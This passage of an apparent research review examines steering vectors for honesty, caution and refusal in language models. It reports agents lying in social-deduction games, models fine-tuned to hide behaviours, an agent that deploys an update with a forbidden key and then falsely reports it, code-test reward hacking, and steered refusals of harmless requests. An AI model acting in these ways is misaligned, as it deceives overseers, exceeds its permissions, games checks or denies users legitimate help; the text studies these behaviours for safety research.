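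The rates that Nguyen and colleagues report allow a rough check of this for hints. From the share of answers that followed the hint and the share of those that hid it, we can work out how often the model mentioned the hint when its answer did and did not follow it. For Gemma-3 12B with the professor hint, the approximate rates are:

| Dataset | Mentions when the answer followed the hint | Mentions when it did not |
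|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69% unsteered, 95% steered | 59% unsteered, 86% steered |
| GPQA | 61% unsteered, 63% steered | 43% unsteered, 60% steered |

On MMLU, steering increased mentions of the hint by about the same amount whether or not the hint had determined the answer. On GPQA, nearly all of the increase came from answers that did not follow the hint, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the model may not have relied on the hints it mentioned in these answers. This looks more like a general increase in mentioning hints than an improvement in identifying when they affect the answer.

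The extra mentions aren't clearly wrong, because a model that considers a hint and rejects it can reasonably say so. A prompt without a hint would be a closer equivalent of the guest's question about dinner. If the steered model acknowledged a hint that wasn't there, the transfer would clearly be literal, but Nguyen and colleagues steered only on prompts that contained a hint.

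## Honesty steering in new settings

Researchers have tried honesty vectors in settings that differ far more from one another than two quizzes do, including party games, audits of secretive models and reports by software agents. The vectors often reduce lying there too. It is harder to establish whether a steered model can distinguish a lie from a bluff or a kept secret, because a model scores better on nearly all of these tests by disclosing more.

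### A vector from confessions

Herbster and colleagues applied one honesty vector in four new settings. They derived the vector from 50 scenarios in which a model accounts for its own failure. The honest and dishonest versions of each system prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

Besides the plain formula, the researchers used target steering and the gentler mirror steering, which correct only the tokens whose activations look dishonest. On 112 new scenarios of the same kind, Llama-3.3-70B scored 93 out of 100 for honesty when instructed to be truthful and 24 when instructed to deflect. Target steering raised the deflecting model's score to 77, the plain formula raised it to 75, and mirror steering raised it to 62.

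These scores come from steering every token, including the prompt's. When the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, target steering reached 42. About two-thirds of its gain therefore depended on changing how the model processed the prompt. Herbster and colleagues suggest that this change weakens the instruction to deflect before the model starts writing. Making a model ignore orders to lie is useful but not quite the same as making it honest, so settings without such orders are more informative.

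The MASK benchmark is only a partial step in that direction. It checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. The lies no longer concern the model's failures, but the pressure remains. The table gives the results for Llama on MASK and in two other settings.

| Setting and measure | Unsteered | Mirror steering | Target steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK: honest answers | 53.6% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
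| *Among Us*: wins for the impostors' opponents | 49% | 80% | 95% |
| Model fine-tuned on risky financial data: honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Same fine-tuned model: misaligned answers | 40.7% | 20.8% | 24.2% |

The plain formula also did well on MASK, at 77.1%. Gains were largest on facts the model had learned or that were in the prompt, and smaller on questions about statistics. In Qwen3.6-27B, all three methods raised the share of honest answers from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%.

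The fine-tuned model shows emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes misaligned behavior in unrelated settings. Herbster and colleagues computed the vector from the original Llama, and it still worked after fine-tuning had changed the weights. Steering raised honesty on MASK well above the original model's 56.3% in this experiment, so it did more than restore the honesty lost in fine-tuning. It also cut misaligned answers by almost half, which gives some support to the general-trait view, since those answers had little to do with confessing mistakes. But more than half of the misaligned answers remained, whereas the original model gave none.

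AuditBench is a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. An investigator, itself a language-model agent, has to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 42–44% of cases without steering, and in only 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. With the confession vector, it succeeded in 83–91%. Indiscriminate confession is unlikely to explain this improvement, because the investigator has to identify the right behaviour. However, the setting is similar to the one the vector came from, since both involve admitting something about oneself. Steering a model with no hidden behaviour would be a good control, because it would show how often steering produces a false confession.

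### Two readings of *Among Us*

*Among Us* is a party game in which impostors secretly work against their crewmates and lie when the group discusses whom to suspect. Herbster and colleagues had language-model agents play a version of it and steered only the two impostors toward honesty. With target steering, the crewmates won 95% of games, up from 49%.

The researchers count this as a success, and there is a good case for that. The training scenarios have no opponents and nothing to win, so a vector that only promoted the wording of confessions would probably have made little difference to the game. The agents in *Among Us* also lie to reach a goal and keep it up over many turns, which is a kind of deception that worries safety researchers. If the game stands in for an agent that deceives its colleagues at work, then stopping the lying is the right outcome.

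The case looks different if *Among Us* is treated simply as a game. Everyone who plays has agreed to a contest in which some players lie, and nobody can play the impostor well without lying. An honest person can bluff at cards and still file an accurate expenses claim. An impostor that admits its role is applying a habit of disclosure where the other players aren't owed the truth, which is literal transfer. The case resembles the birthday guest's question about dinner more than the tenant's question about damp.

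Steering may also have made the impostors play badly. Win rates don't show whether an impostor lost by confessing or by arguing poorly. Herbster and colleagues attribute the result to honesty because, they say, neither selective method measurably reduces ability, but in their tests this setting of target steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points. Mirror steering lowered it by only about 3 points and still raised the crewmates' wins to 80%, so poor play probably explains a minority of the effect. The crewmates' win rate also rose well above its baseline in Qwen3.6-27B, where target steering barely changed MMLU scores.

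The result is strong evidence that the vector affects behavior in settings very different from the one it was derived from. If bluffing is permitted, the result is also some evidence that those effects don't fit the context. A developer could reasonably reply that a model should refuse to deceive even in a game, because a model that lies whenever it judges lying to be allowed may judge wrongly. The steered impostors did the right thing by that standard, which is stricter than ordinary honesty.

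### A game with no instruction to deceive

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which no role calls for lying, unlike the impostor role in *Among Us*. Four agents each choose one of four rooms that look identical. Three rooms hold food and one is the "death room". An agent scores 2 if it is alone with food, 1 if it shares with one other agent, 0 in a larger crowd, and −1 in the death room. One agent privately learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents chat for 35 seconds, then have 35 seconds to vote. The informed agent's prompt tells it to maximise its score, but doesn't tell it to lie or keep quiet.

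If the informed agent says nothing and each agent enters a different room, three agents score 2 and one scores −1, for a total of 5. If it warns the others and they split up among the food rooms, two agents score 2 and two score 1, for a total of 6. Honesty raises the group's total, but the informed agent risks having to share a room.

Across eight frontier models, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games, at the least by staying silent. Rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A small change to the prompts, which told every agent that one of them had the information but not which one, cut the rate from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. This is an if-then pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda described, so a model's honesty score in one version of the game is a poor guide to its score in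 another.

For the steering experiment, Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and Gemma 4 31B as the other three agents. They applied the confession vector with target steering at four strengths, running 49 games at each. Even strength 0 is a weak intervention, because it still moves dishonest-looking tokens to the average position of the honest training examples. For comparison, they tested a version of Qwen that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on the same data. This training pushes the model toward honest answers while disturbing its inputs, to make the honesty harder to dislodge.

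| Condition | Deceptive games | Mixed | Honest | Games in which another agent entered the death room | Informed agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 86% | 6% | 8% | 92% | 1.80 |
| Strength 0 | 67% | 16% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 |
| Strength 12 | 35% | 24% | 41% | 69% | 1.71 |
| Strength 24 | 4% | 29% | 67% | 12% | 1.33 |
| Strength 36 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 0% | 1.27 |
| Adversarial training | 6% | 0% | 94% | 22% | 1.37 |

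The count of zero deceptive games at strength 36 excludes mixed games, in which the agent behaved both honestly and deceptively. In one mixed game at strength 12, the agent advised the others to avoid the south room and later assigned a player to it. At strength 36 there were four mixed games and no purely deceptive ones, while the trained model had three deceptive games and no mixed ones. On this evidence, steering and training reduced deception about equally well.

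The steered and trained models differed more in how other agents responded to their warnings. Only 4% of agents who heard a warning from the steered model voiced doubts, compared with 37% for the trained model, whose warnings were a single terse line. That may be why another agent still entered the death room in 22% of the trained model's games.

The vector does more than make a model disregard orders to lie, since the agents here had no such orders. The results are also evidence against literal transfer of wording, because the vector came from apologetic accounts of past mistakes, yet the steered agents gave timely warnings about a danger ahead. One interrupted the discussion to tell a player that the room it had just chosen was the deadly one. A general trait of honesty should produce such warnings in this game.

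However, the game can't distinguish a model that discloses what others need from one that discloses everything it knows, because both would do equally well. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares information that the others need nor uses it to help them. In 29 of the 42 deceptive games without steering, the agent kept silent or went along with a plan that sent someone to the death room. In the other 13, the agent itself proposed the room to someone. Steering therefore mostly turned silence into disclosure, and silence had counted as dishonest in all the confession scenarios. Giving the informed agent a harmless secret as well, such as which player will receive a surprise prize after the game, could show whether it discloses more than the others need.

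Casey and colleagues acknowledge that silence is also a rational strategy in *Four Bridges*, so steering arguably spoiled legitimate play again. The objection is weaker here than in *Among Us*, where crewmates know that there are impostors among them. The uninformed agents in *Four Bridges* don't know that someone might be misleading them, so they can't be said to have accepted that risk.

#### Costs in score and coherence

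The informed agent's average score fell from 1.80 to 1.27 at the highest strength, below the 1.5 it would have averaged if it had been as likely as the others to end up alone. It was alone with food in 27% of those games and, judging by its score, shared with exactly one other agent in the rest. It never joined a larger group or entered the death room, so the whole loss came from sharing. Casey and colleagues think the Gemma agents, which responded faster, acted on the warnings before the informed agent got a room to itself, but they can't rule out some loss of ability.

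They did not have a judge score coherence. Every vote registered and no message in the games degenerated into repetition, but they had capped the agent's private notes at 300 characters to save time. When they replayed one recorded game without the cap, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.1% without steering to 9.8% at strength 36. In one turn, the steered model repeated the same four sentences for 976 tokens. The trained model did not loop. The strength that eliminated purely deceptive games is close to one that damages longer text, and the cap may have hidden this damage.

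The study also isn't a fully independent check on the vector, since two of its authors helped to develop it.

### False reports by agents

An agent that has done something wrong has a reason to lie about it. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents office tasks with simulated tools, in which one fact decides whether an important step is allowed. In one episode, the model Muse-Glimmer-30B deployed a software update with a colleague's personal key, which the rules forbade. It then asked the colleague for permission as if it had not yet deployed the update. When the colleague refused, it reported that the deployment could not proceed.

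To compute an honesty vector, the researchers returned to the moment before the model wrote its report and had it write several versions from the same history. Within each episode, they subtracted the average activation of the false reports from that of the honest ones, then averaged these differences over 87 episodes. Both kinds of report describe the same events, so differences in topic, a usual source of contamination, largely cancel.

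They then steered Muse on 110 new episodes, and later on another 196. As a control, they used a random direction with a push of the same size. The percentages are shares of reports that were false:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First set: no steering, then honesty vector | 71% | 44% |
| First set: no steering, then random direction | 71% | 69% |
| First set: random direction, then honesty vector | 67% | 45% |
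| Second set: no steering, then honesty vector | 77% | 52% |
| Second set: random direction, then honesty vector | 75% | 49% |

The drop from 67% to 45% is thus the difference between two steered conditions. The drop was slightly larger relative to no steering. Steering with the random direction had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself reduce false reports.

The control is weaker than it looks, however, because the random direction disturbed the model less than the honesty vector did. With the random direction, 96% of episodes produced usable reports, compared with 80% with the honesty vector. Honesty-steered outputs were also much longer in the second set, at 766 tokens against 412, and some of the text was garbled. A refined test with stricter limits on length and missing reports did not pass. A better test of whether honesty is what matters would use a control vector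 that disturbs the model about as much, such as one computed from long reports minus short ones.

Labelling errors probably don't inflate the result. In a blind check, the judge model had wrongly labelled many unsteered reports as candid, but fewer steered ones, and correcting for this increased the estimated benefit. In the second set, though, false reports fell by 25 percentage points while candid ones rose by only 13, from 11% to 24%. The remaining 12 points are presumably reports that neither mentioned the forbidden step nor denied it.

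The vector came from episodes in which the agent had asked for permission too late. Fayyazi and colleagues also tried it in episodes where this rarely happened and the lies took other forms, and the failure there is the most informative result about transfer. Although the model, tasks and trait were the same, the share of false reports rose from 48% to 60%, and the main test showed no improvement. After a refused request, the agent tends to tell the same lie, that it could not do what it had in fact done, and the vector may counteract that particular lie.

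A transfer matrix suggests another explanation, which is that the new episodes may be hard to change with any vector of this type, like the quiz whose own vector had no effect on it. When the researchers rebuilt the vector from the new kind of episode, no strength they tried worked well enough to justify a further test. In the comparison they report, 53% of reports were false with or without the vector.

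### A coding vector and lies in fiction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) begins with cheating at code and ends with lying in short stories. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the intended task. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Without steering, it cheated on 27% of the problems.

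Researchers built a vector by contrasting sentences in the model's reasoning where it was hacking the tests with sentences where it declined to. Among the words the vector most promotes are "disguised" and "trick" in one direction, and the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct" in the other, so it seems to represent something broader than how to pass tests. Steering with the vector also reduced reward hacking on tasks in ordinary language, although the researchers had to adjust the settings for the new domain.

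In the fiction test, the model wrote stories in which the protagonist faces one direct question and an honest answer would have bad consequences. It wrote 20 stories at each steering strength for each of six prompts, three of them adapted from *Seinfeld* episodes. Steering toward reward hacking made the characters lie more and answer honestly less. Steering away from it had a weaker, opposite effect. Meek and colleagues suggest that this difference in strength may reflect the vector's geometry, how well it generalises, or how often the characters lied without steering.

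No character in the stories was writing code, so this is good evidence that the vector represents something general about deceit. Vectors from stories about Alex similarly affected the Assistant, but here the transfer is from the model's own conduct to its characters.

However, writing a character who lies is not dishonest, and an operator who steers a coding assistant away from cheating has no reason to want more truthful characters in its fiction. The spillover into these stories is harmless because the prompts allowed the protagonist to answer either honestly or dishonestly. A stricter test would use a prompt that requires a liar, such as a con man selling a fake diamond. If the steered model had him tell his victim that the diamond is glass, the vector would have damaged the story.

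### Permitted deception as a test

All four studies include cases where withholding or inventing could be appropriate, but none tests whether a steered model still does so when it should. *Among Us* permits lying, but Herbster and colleagues score less lying as better. In *Four Bridges*, one agent has private information, but only helping the others counts as honest. The fiction test comes closest, since invention is clearly appropriate there, but it measures how often characters lie, not whether the story did what the user asked. None of the four includes a harmless secret or a case that calls for tact.

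Each permitted case needs a partner in the same setting where the model owes someone the truth, so that a model can't pass by reacting to words like "game" or "story". Here are some invented examples:

| Kind of case | Withholding or inventing is proper | Sign of literal transfer | The truth is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A user wants a scene in which a jeweller sells a fake diamond | The jeweller admits that it is glass | The user asks whether the scene copies a published story, and it does |
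| Games | A crewmate asks an impostor where it was | The impostor admits sabotage | The organiser asks whether it read other players' private messages, and it did |
| Secrets | A colleague asks when Sam will be back from sick leave | The model gives the date and Sam's diagnosis | Sam asks whether the model has told anyone the diagnosis, and it has |
| Tact | A beginner asks what works in their first painting | The model lists every flaw | The beginner asks whether it is good enough for a competition with a high entry fee |

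Transfer that fits the new context would change answers in the last column but not in the second. A model that refuses to discuss Sam's health at all would also pass the second column, so the test has to score false statements, silence and open refusals separately, as *Trilemma* did.

Fayyazi and colleagues could run a useful control with the tasks they already have. Each task has a twin in which the same step is authorised, but they used honesty steering only on reports that followed a violation. If they also steered reports on the authorised twins, an honest agent would say what it had done, while an agent with a habit of confessing might apologise for breaking a rule that it had followed.

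## Caution steering: better judgement or a lower threshold

Caution is easier to score than honesty because a warning is often plainly right or wrong. If a model calls a building unsafe after an earthquake, engineers can check. If a steered model catches more unsafe buildings than before, it may have become better at recognising damage, or it may just be calling more buildings unsafe, including sound ones. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish these two explanations.

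### Discrimination and criterion

The theory uses two rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model calls unsafe, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other buildings that it calls unsafe. Discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

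The formulas assume that each building gives the model some amount of evidence of danger, and that the model says "unsafe" when the evidence passes a threshold. The amounts of evidence for unsafe buildings and for other buildings form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks is d′, and c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A model with a high c needs a lot of evidence before it says "unsafe".

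In an invented example, an unsteered model has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so d′ is 1 and c is 0.5. One vector raises hits to 84% and false alarms to 50%. This leaves d′ at 1 and lowers c to −0.5, as if the vector had added the same amount to the evidence for every building. Another vector raises hits to 84% and leaves false alarms at 16%. This raises d′ to 2, which means the model has become better at telling the buildings apart.

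*Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether this theory fits language models. Manipulations that biased the models' answers moved the criterion and left discrimination approximately unchanged, as the theory requires. When a prompt stated how common one answer was, models that had only learned to predict text shifted their log-odds by nearly the same amount on every text. In most models with further training, the shift varied considerably from text to text, so a change of criterion does not always shift the log-odds equally on every text.

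Acting on weaker evidence of danger is part of what caution means, so a lower criterion isn't necessarily a failure. But for the trait to fit its context, the criterion should fall most where missing a danger would do the most harm.

### A fear vector and earthquake damage

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, as it graded earthquake-damaged buildings Green (safe to enter), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were Red. Without steering, the model called only 10 buildings Red, all correctly, and missed the other 27.

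Fear tends to make people judge risks as higher, so Zhou tried a fear vector, made by contrasting frightening and neutral scenes in a set of photographs with emotion labels. To keep the vector from simply detecting rubble, Zhou first removed pictures related to disasters or damaged buildings, which ruled out 45% of the frightening ones. Zhou also fixed the vector and its strength before testing it on the buildings.

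The unsteered model had 10 hits in 37 and no false alarms in 28. A rate of zero would make z infinite, so Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

$$H = \frac{10.5}{38} = 0.276, \qquad F = \frac{0.5}{29} = 0.017$$

$$d' = -0.594 - (-2.114) = 1.52, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.594 - 2.114) = 1.35$$

With the fear vector, the model labelled 38 buildings Red, with 28 hits and 10 false alarms. It identified 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%. The same correction gives a hit rate of 0.750 and a false-alarm rate of 0.362, so d′ is 1.03 and the criterion c is −0.16. The criterion therefore fell by 1.515 and d′ by 0.493, which matches the changes Zhou reports.

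The table compares this result with other conditions. Where Zhou gives only rates or scores, the counts follow from them.

| Condition | Hits (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector of the same length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
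| Unsteered, with accurate damage descriptions | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |

The fear vector clearly transferred to a new domain. It came from emotional photographs and changed an engineering judgement, in opposite directions when Zhou added and subtracted it. A happiness vector at the same strength produced just one extra hit. (Zhou found no usable strength for a sadness vector, so the effect may belong to unpleasant emotions in general rather than to fear.)

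But the steered model's caution was poorly targeted. More than a quarter of its Red verdicts were wrong, even though its totals of 13 Green, 14 Yellow and 38 Red were close to the true 17, 11 and 37. The last row of the table shows better judgement: when Zhou replaced the model's own descriptions of the damage with accurate ones, it caught 13 more unsafe buildings with no false alarms.

#### How certain is the fall in discrimination?

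The fall in d′ is much less certain than the fall in c. If the unsteered model had made one false alarm, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with steering, while c would still have fallen by 1.27. The random vector lowered d′ more than the fear vector did and caused only two false alarms.

Zhou also lowered the unsteered model's threshold directly, using its own probabilities, until it gave 38 Red verdicts. This gave 25 hits and 13 false alarms, for a d′ of 0.53. Zhou concludes that steering preserves discrimination better than moving the threshold. However, moving a threshold can't change the evidence behind it, so the drop from 1.52 to 0.53 suggests that two bell curves of equal width describe this model poorly. At the same number of Red verdicts, the steered model caught three more unsafe buildings, too few to show that steering improved its judgement. The experiment therefore shows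 a large change in criterion but doesn't settle whether discrimination changed.

#### Where the push acts

The model first described the damage to each building, then used that description, similar past cases and inspection rules to choose a verdict. Steering only the description stage produced 94% of the increase in hits, while steering only the verdict stage added one hit.

The vector therefore did more than make the word "unsafe" more likely, which is all the simplest same-push account predicts. It also did more than make the model describe worse damage, because the average severity in the descriptions rose whether Zhou added or subtracted the vector. It is unclear what in the descriptions changed the verdicts.

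### When a lower threshold is worth having

Steering caught 18 more unsafe buildings and wrongly condemned 10 others. This is a net improvement if missing an unsafe building is more than 10/18, or about 0.56, times as bad as a false alarm. That seems very likely when people could be inside. Some of the false alarms may also have been Yellow buildings, where an overly strict verdict matters less.

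However, more than half of the test buildings were unsafe. In a town where one building in ten is unsafe, the same rates would add about 49 hits and 321 false alarms per 1,000 buildings, or six to seven false alarms for each extra hit. This could still be worthwhile if a Red verdict only triggers a second inspection, but perhaps not if it requires evacuating a hospital.

A sensible inspector would take these differences into account. A researcher could test whether a steered model does by showing it the same photographs with different notes about the consequences of an error. In one version, people will sleep in the building tonight, while in another the building is an empty shed and the engineers can inspect only a few sites. If the vector lowers the criterion by the same amount in both, the model has not adapted its caution to the stakes. Zhou did not vary the consequences of errors.

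### Threshold shifts in other decisions

The damage study covers one model and 65 buildings, but other models show a similar pattern. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how readily models decide to act. They asked models whether using a certain tool would be wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They computed a vector toward acting from each model's "Yes" and "No" answers. They then steered five models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model should call an external tool or hold back.

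All five models became more likely to act. Mistral-Small-24B changed the most. Its tool calls rose from 37% to 55% of cases, and its criterion fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points in any model and fell in three of them. Discrimination stayed fairly steady, partly because the researchers only considered steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Some of the shifts were small. Eleven of sixteen models moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed both checks that the effect was specific to the vector.

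A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them without steering on six other benchmarks. On every benchmark that the researchers could score, each model became more ready to act. On the five benchmarks with a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold, that measure stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had been too ready.

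For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on correct answers to the tool questions. This raised discrimination, and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over consistently to the other benchmarks and transferred less widely than the shift in threshold.

Much of the effect of steering may be a preference for one answer. On benchmarks with fixed answer words, adding a constant to one word's score worked about as well as steering, much as Yuan and Vlachos found for "contradiction". But two of the trained models showed more than this preference, shifting further on two benchmarks without a yes-or-no answer than similar models that had learned only to favour "Yes".

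### Fear and anger in gambles

Gambles allow a finer test because researchers can vary the odds while keeping the question the same. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a model fearful or angry: a prompt telling it to act as a person who feels the emotion, and a steering vector derived from emotional and neutral text. Their main results are for Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

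In a typical choice, the model could take $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55. The gamble is worth $22 on average, so its expected value is $2 more than the sure sum. The researchers fitted the model's choices with

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau\,\Delta EV + b)}}$$

where ΔEV is the difference in expected value, τ is how sharply the model responds to that difference, and b is its general readiness to gamble. The roles of τ and b are similar to those of discrimination and criterion.

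With no emotion induced, the model gambled almost exactly when the expected value favoured it. With the fear prompt, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. With the anger prompt, it gambled more, even when the odds were against it. The vectors shifted choices in the same directions as the prompts, but by less, and the steered model still gambled more as the expected value improved. This looks more like a change in b than a loss of judgement, although the model's judgement may also have become somewhat less sharp.

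The gambles were all worth within 15% of the sure sum, which may be why prompting looks cruder than steering in this comparison. A sensible person who dislikes risk might turn down every one of them and still accept a gamble worth three times as much. The model may therefore still respond to the odds under the fear prompt, but with a very high threshold for accepting a gamble.

Coin flips with losses gave a similar result. The model rejected every bet under the fear prompt, but under the fear vector it required a fixed extra gain before it would accept any possible loss, as we would expect from a uniform push toward safety. Another test fits that explanation less well, because the vector made the model underweight small and moderate chances of winning but had less effect on large ones.

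Steering also had less reliable effects than prompting, and some apparent caution may be confusion. In one published example, a fear-steered Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote that it was shaking, began treating the question as asking which option was worse, and eventually chose the $100. A count of choices would record this as a preference for the safe option.

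Comparisons between emotions are uncertain too, because some vectors work better than others. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, researchers steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to name their emotion. At the best strength, the anger vector made "anger" the leading answer at 29 of 88 layers, but the fear vector made "fear" the leading answer at only 7.

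### A readable direction that did not control wagers

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that tracked a feature of the prompt but had no reliable effect on bets. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett looked for this distinction in the model by contrasting prompts about settled gains and losses with prompts about open ones.

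The direction worked well as a measurement. In 91% of 756 new pairs of prompts, the settled version lay further along it than the open one. The researchers then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, but the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered toward "settled" or "open".

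The steered direction represents whether an outcome is settled, so this result is not a failed test of a caution vector. Whether an outcome is settled affects risk-taking in people but may not affect it in the same way in this model. In a separate test of 25 unsteered models, settled losses tended to increase wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. The steering may also have been too weak or in the wrong place, since the researchers tried only one layer and only the last token. A closely related vector barely changed how often Gemma labelled a scenario as settled. The rate was 12% with negative steering, 14% with none and 20% with positive steering.

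Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had more success with the larger Gemma-2-9B. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles and fitted a vector to its preferences. The vector could make the model either more or less willing to take risks on four new gambles, whereas a vector computed from words for risk and safety had little effect. They also report that the fitted vector worked on tasks unlike the original choices, such as rating the riskiness of real-world events. However, they picked the best layer separately for each task (layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings), so a vector with fixed settings might transfer less well.

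A vector fitted to choices can also be very narrow. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two games, one with cards to turn over and one with a balloon to pump up. In both, the player can keep going for more reward but risks a loss, so a general trait of caution should affect play in both. Vectors from a model's own choices in one game strongly changed its play in that game, but kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people did not reliably change play in either game.

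These results seem to conflict with the fear vector's transfer from photographs to buildings. Emotion vectors may mainly change what a model writes, and its decisions may change when they depend on that writing. Zhou's model described the damage before it gave a verdict, and steering the verdict alone did almost nothing. Tak and colleagues found that steering was largely cosmetic on many tasks unless the model reasoned first. By contrast, Kocielnik and colleagues read each choice from the model's answer probabilities, and Walsh and Barkett asked for just two numbers. The studies differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would apply one fear vector to the card and balloon games, with and without written reasoning.

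## Refusal steering on harmless requests

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B toward refusal and asked it how to learn Spanish, which it normally explains. The steered model declined, adding, "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor." Both the refusal and the excuse came from examples about drugs and weapons, where they made sense. This is an unusually clear case of literal transfer because nothing about a question on learning Spanish calls for either.

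Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to find 250 features that were more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, such as what the speed of light is. They held those features at their average level for harmful requests while asking Gemma 50 harmless questions, and it refused 8 of them. Gemma also declines questions about itself, such as what its system prompt is, and steering with features from those questions made it refuse 7 of the 50. Three sets of random features at matched levels produced no refusals on the same 50 questions.

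The type of excuse depended on which features the researchers used. Features from harmful requests made Gemma talk about danger. With features from questions about the model, Gemma answered the same kind of question with "I'm a large language model, so I can't personally learn or experience". The effect is modest, since Gemma still answered most of the 50 questions properly, but the results with random features suggest that it isn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

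Another experiment tested whether steering could change the reason a model gives for refusing. Khindkar and Povarova took ten questions about the model itself that Gemma already declined to answer, and added a vector computed from harmful requests minus ordinary ones. Words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while a random vector gave at most 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it would not assist in "any illegal or harmful activities". The reverse test worked less well. On harmful requests, adding the vector computed from questions about the model raised phrases like "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. At least when it is computed from harmful requests, a refusal vector carries the vocabulary of its examples as well as a tendency to refuse.

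### Eleven refusal directions

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories, using activations from just before the response began. Each direction came from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Most of the directions were far from parallel, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to right angles. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same category nearly always had similarities above 0.95.

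The researchers then steered Gemma-2-9B along each direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused, then the share of harmless requests that it refused.

| Requests that the direction came from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% |
| Leave out necessary information | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% |
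| Have no definite answer | 94%, 22% | 96%, 40% | 98%, 71% |
| Need abilities the model lacks | 89%, 22% | 91%, 38% | 95%, 69% |
| Raise safety concerns | 97%, 27% | 99%, 56% | 99%, 96% |
| Ask for help with a crime | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% |
| Ask for hate speech | 94%, 22% | 98%, 65% | 100%, 100% |
| Concern inappropriate topics | 93%, 21% | 99%, 60% | 100%, 99% |
| Ask for professional advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% |
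| Are harmful in general | 95%, 25% | 97%, 59% | 100%, 99% |
| Come from XSTest, a test of over-refusal | 96%, 24% | 95%, 65% | 100%, 96% |

At a strength of 100, the model refused at least 88% of harmless requests, whichever direction was used to steer it. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 increased the average refusal rate from 94% to 96% for harmful requests and from 23% to 55% for harmless ones. The rate for harmful requests was already near its maximum, but an operator who raised the strength in this range would still gain little besides over-refusals.

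#### Is any direction selective?

At a strength of 30, the first four directions in the table led the model to refuse 38–40% of harmless requests, compared with 56–82% for the others. This may be because they have a weaker effect per unit of strength, not because they are more selective. Steering at 60 along the direction from requests that treat the model as a person gave refusal rates of 100% and 66%, nearly the same as the 98% and 66% from steering at 30 along the direction from requests for help with a crime.

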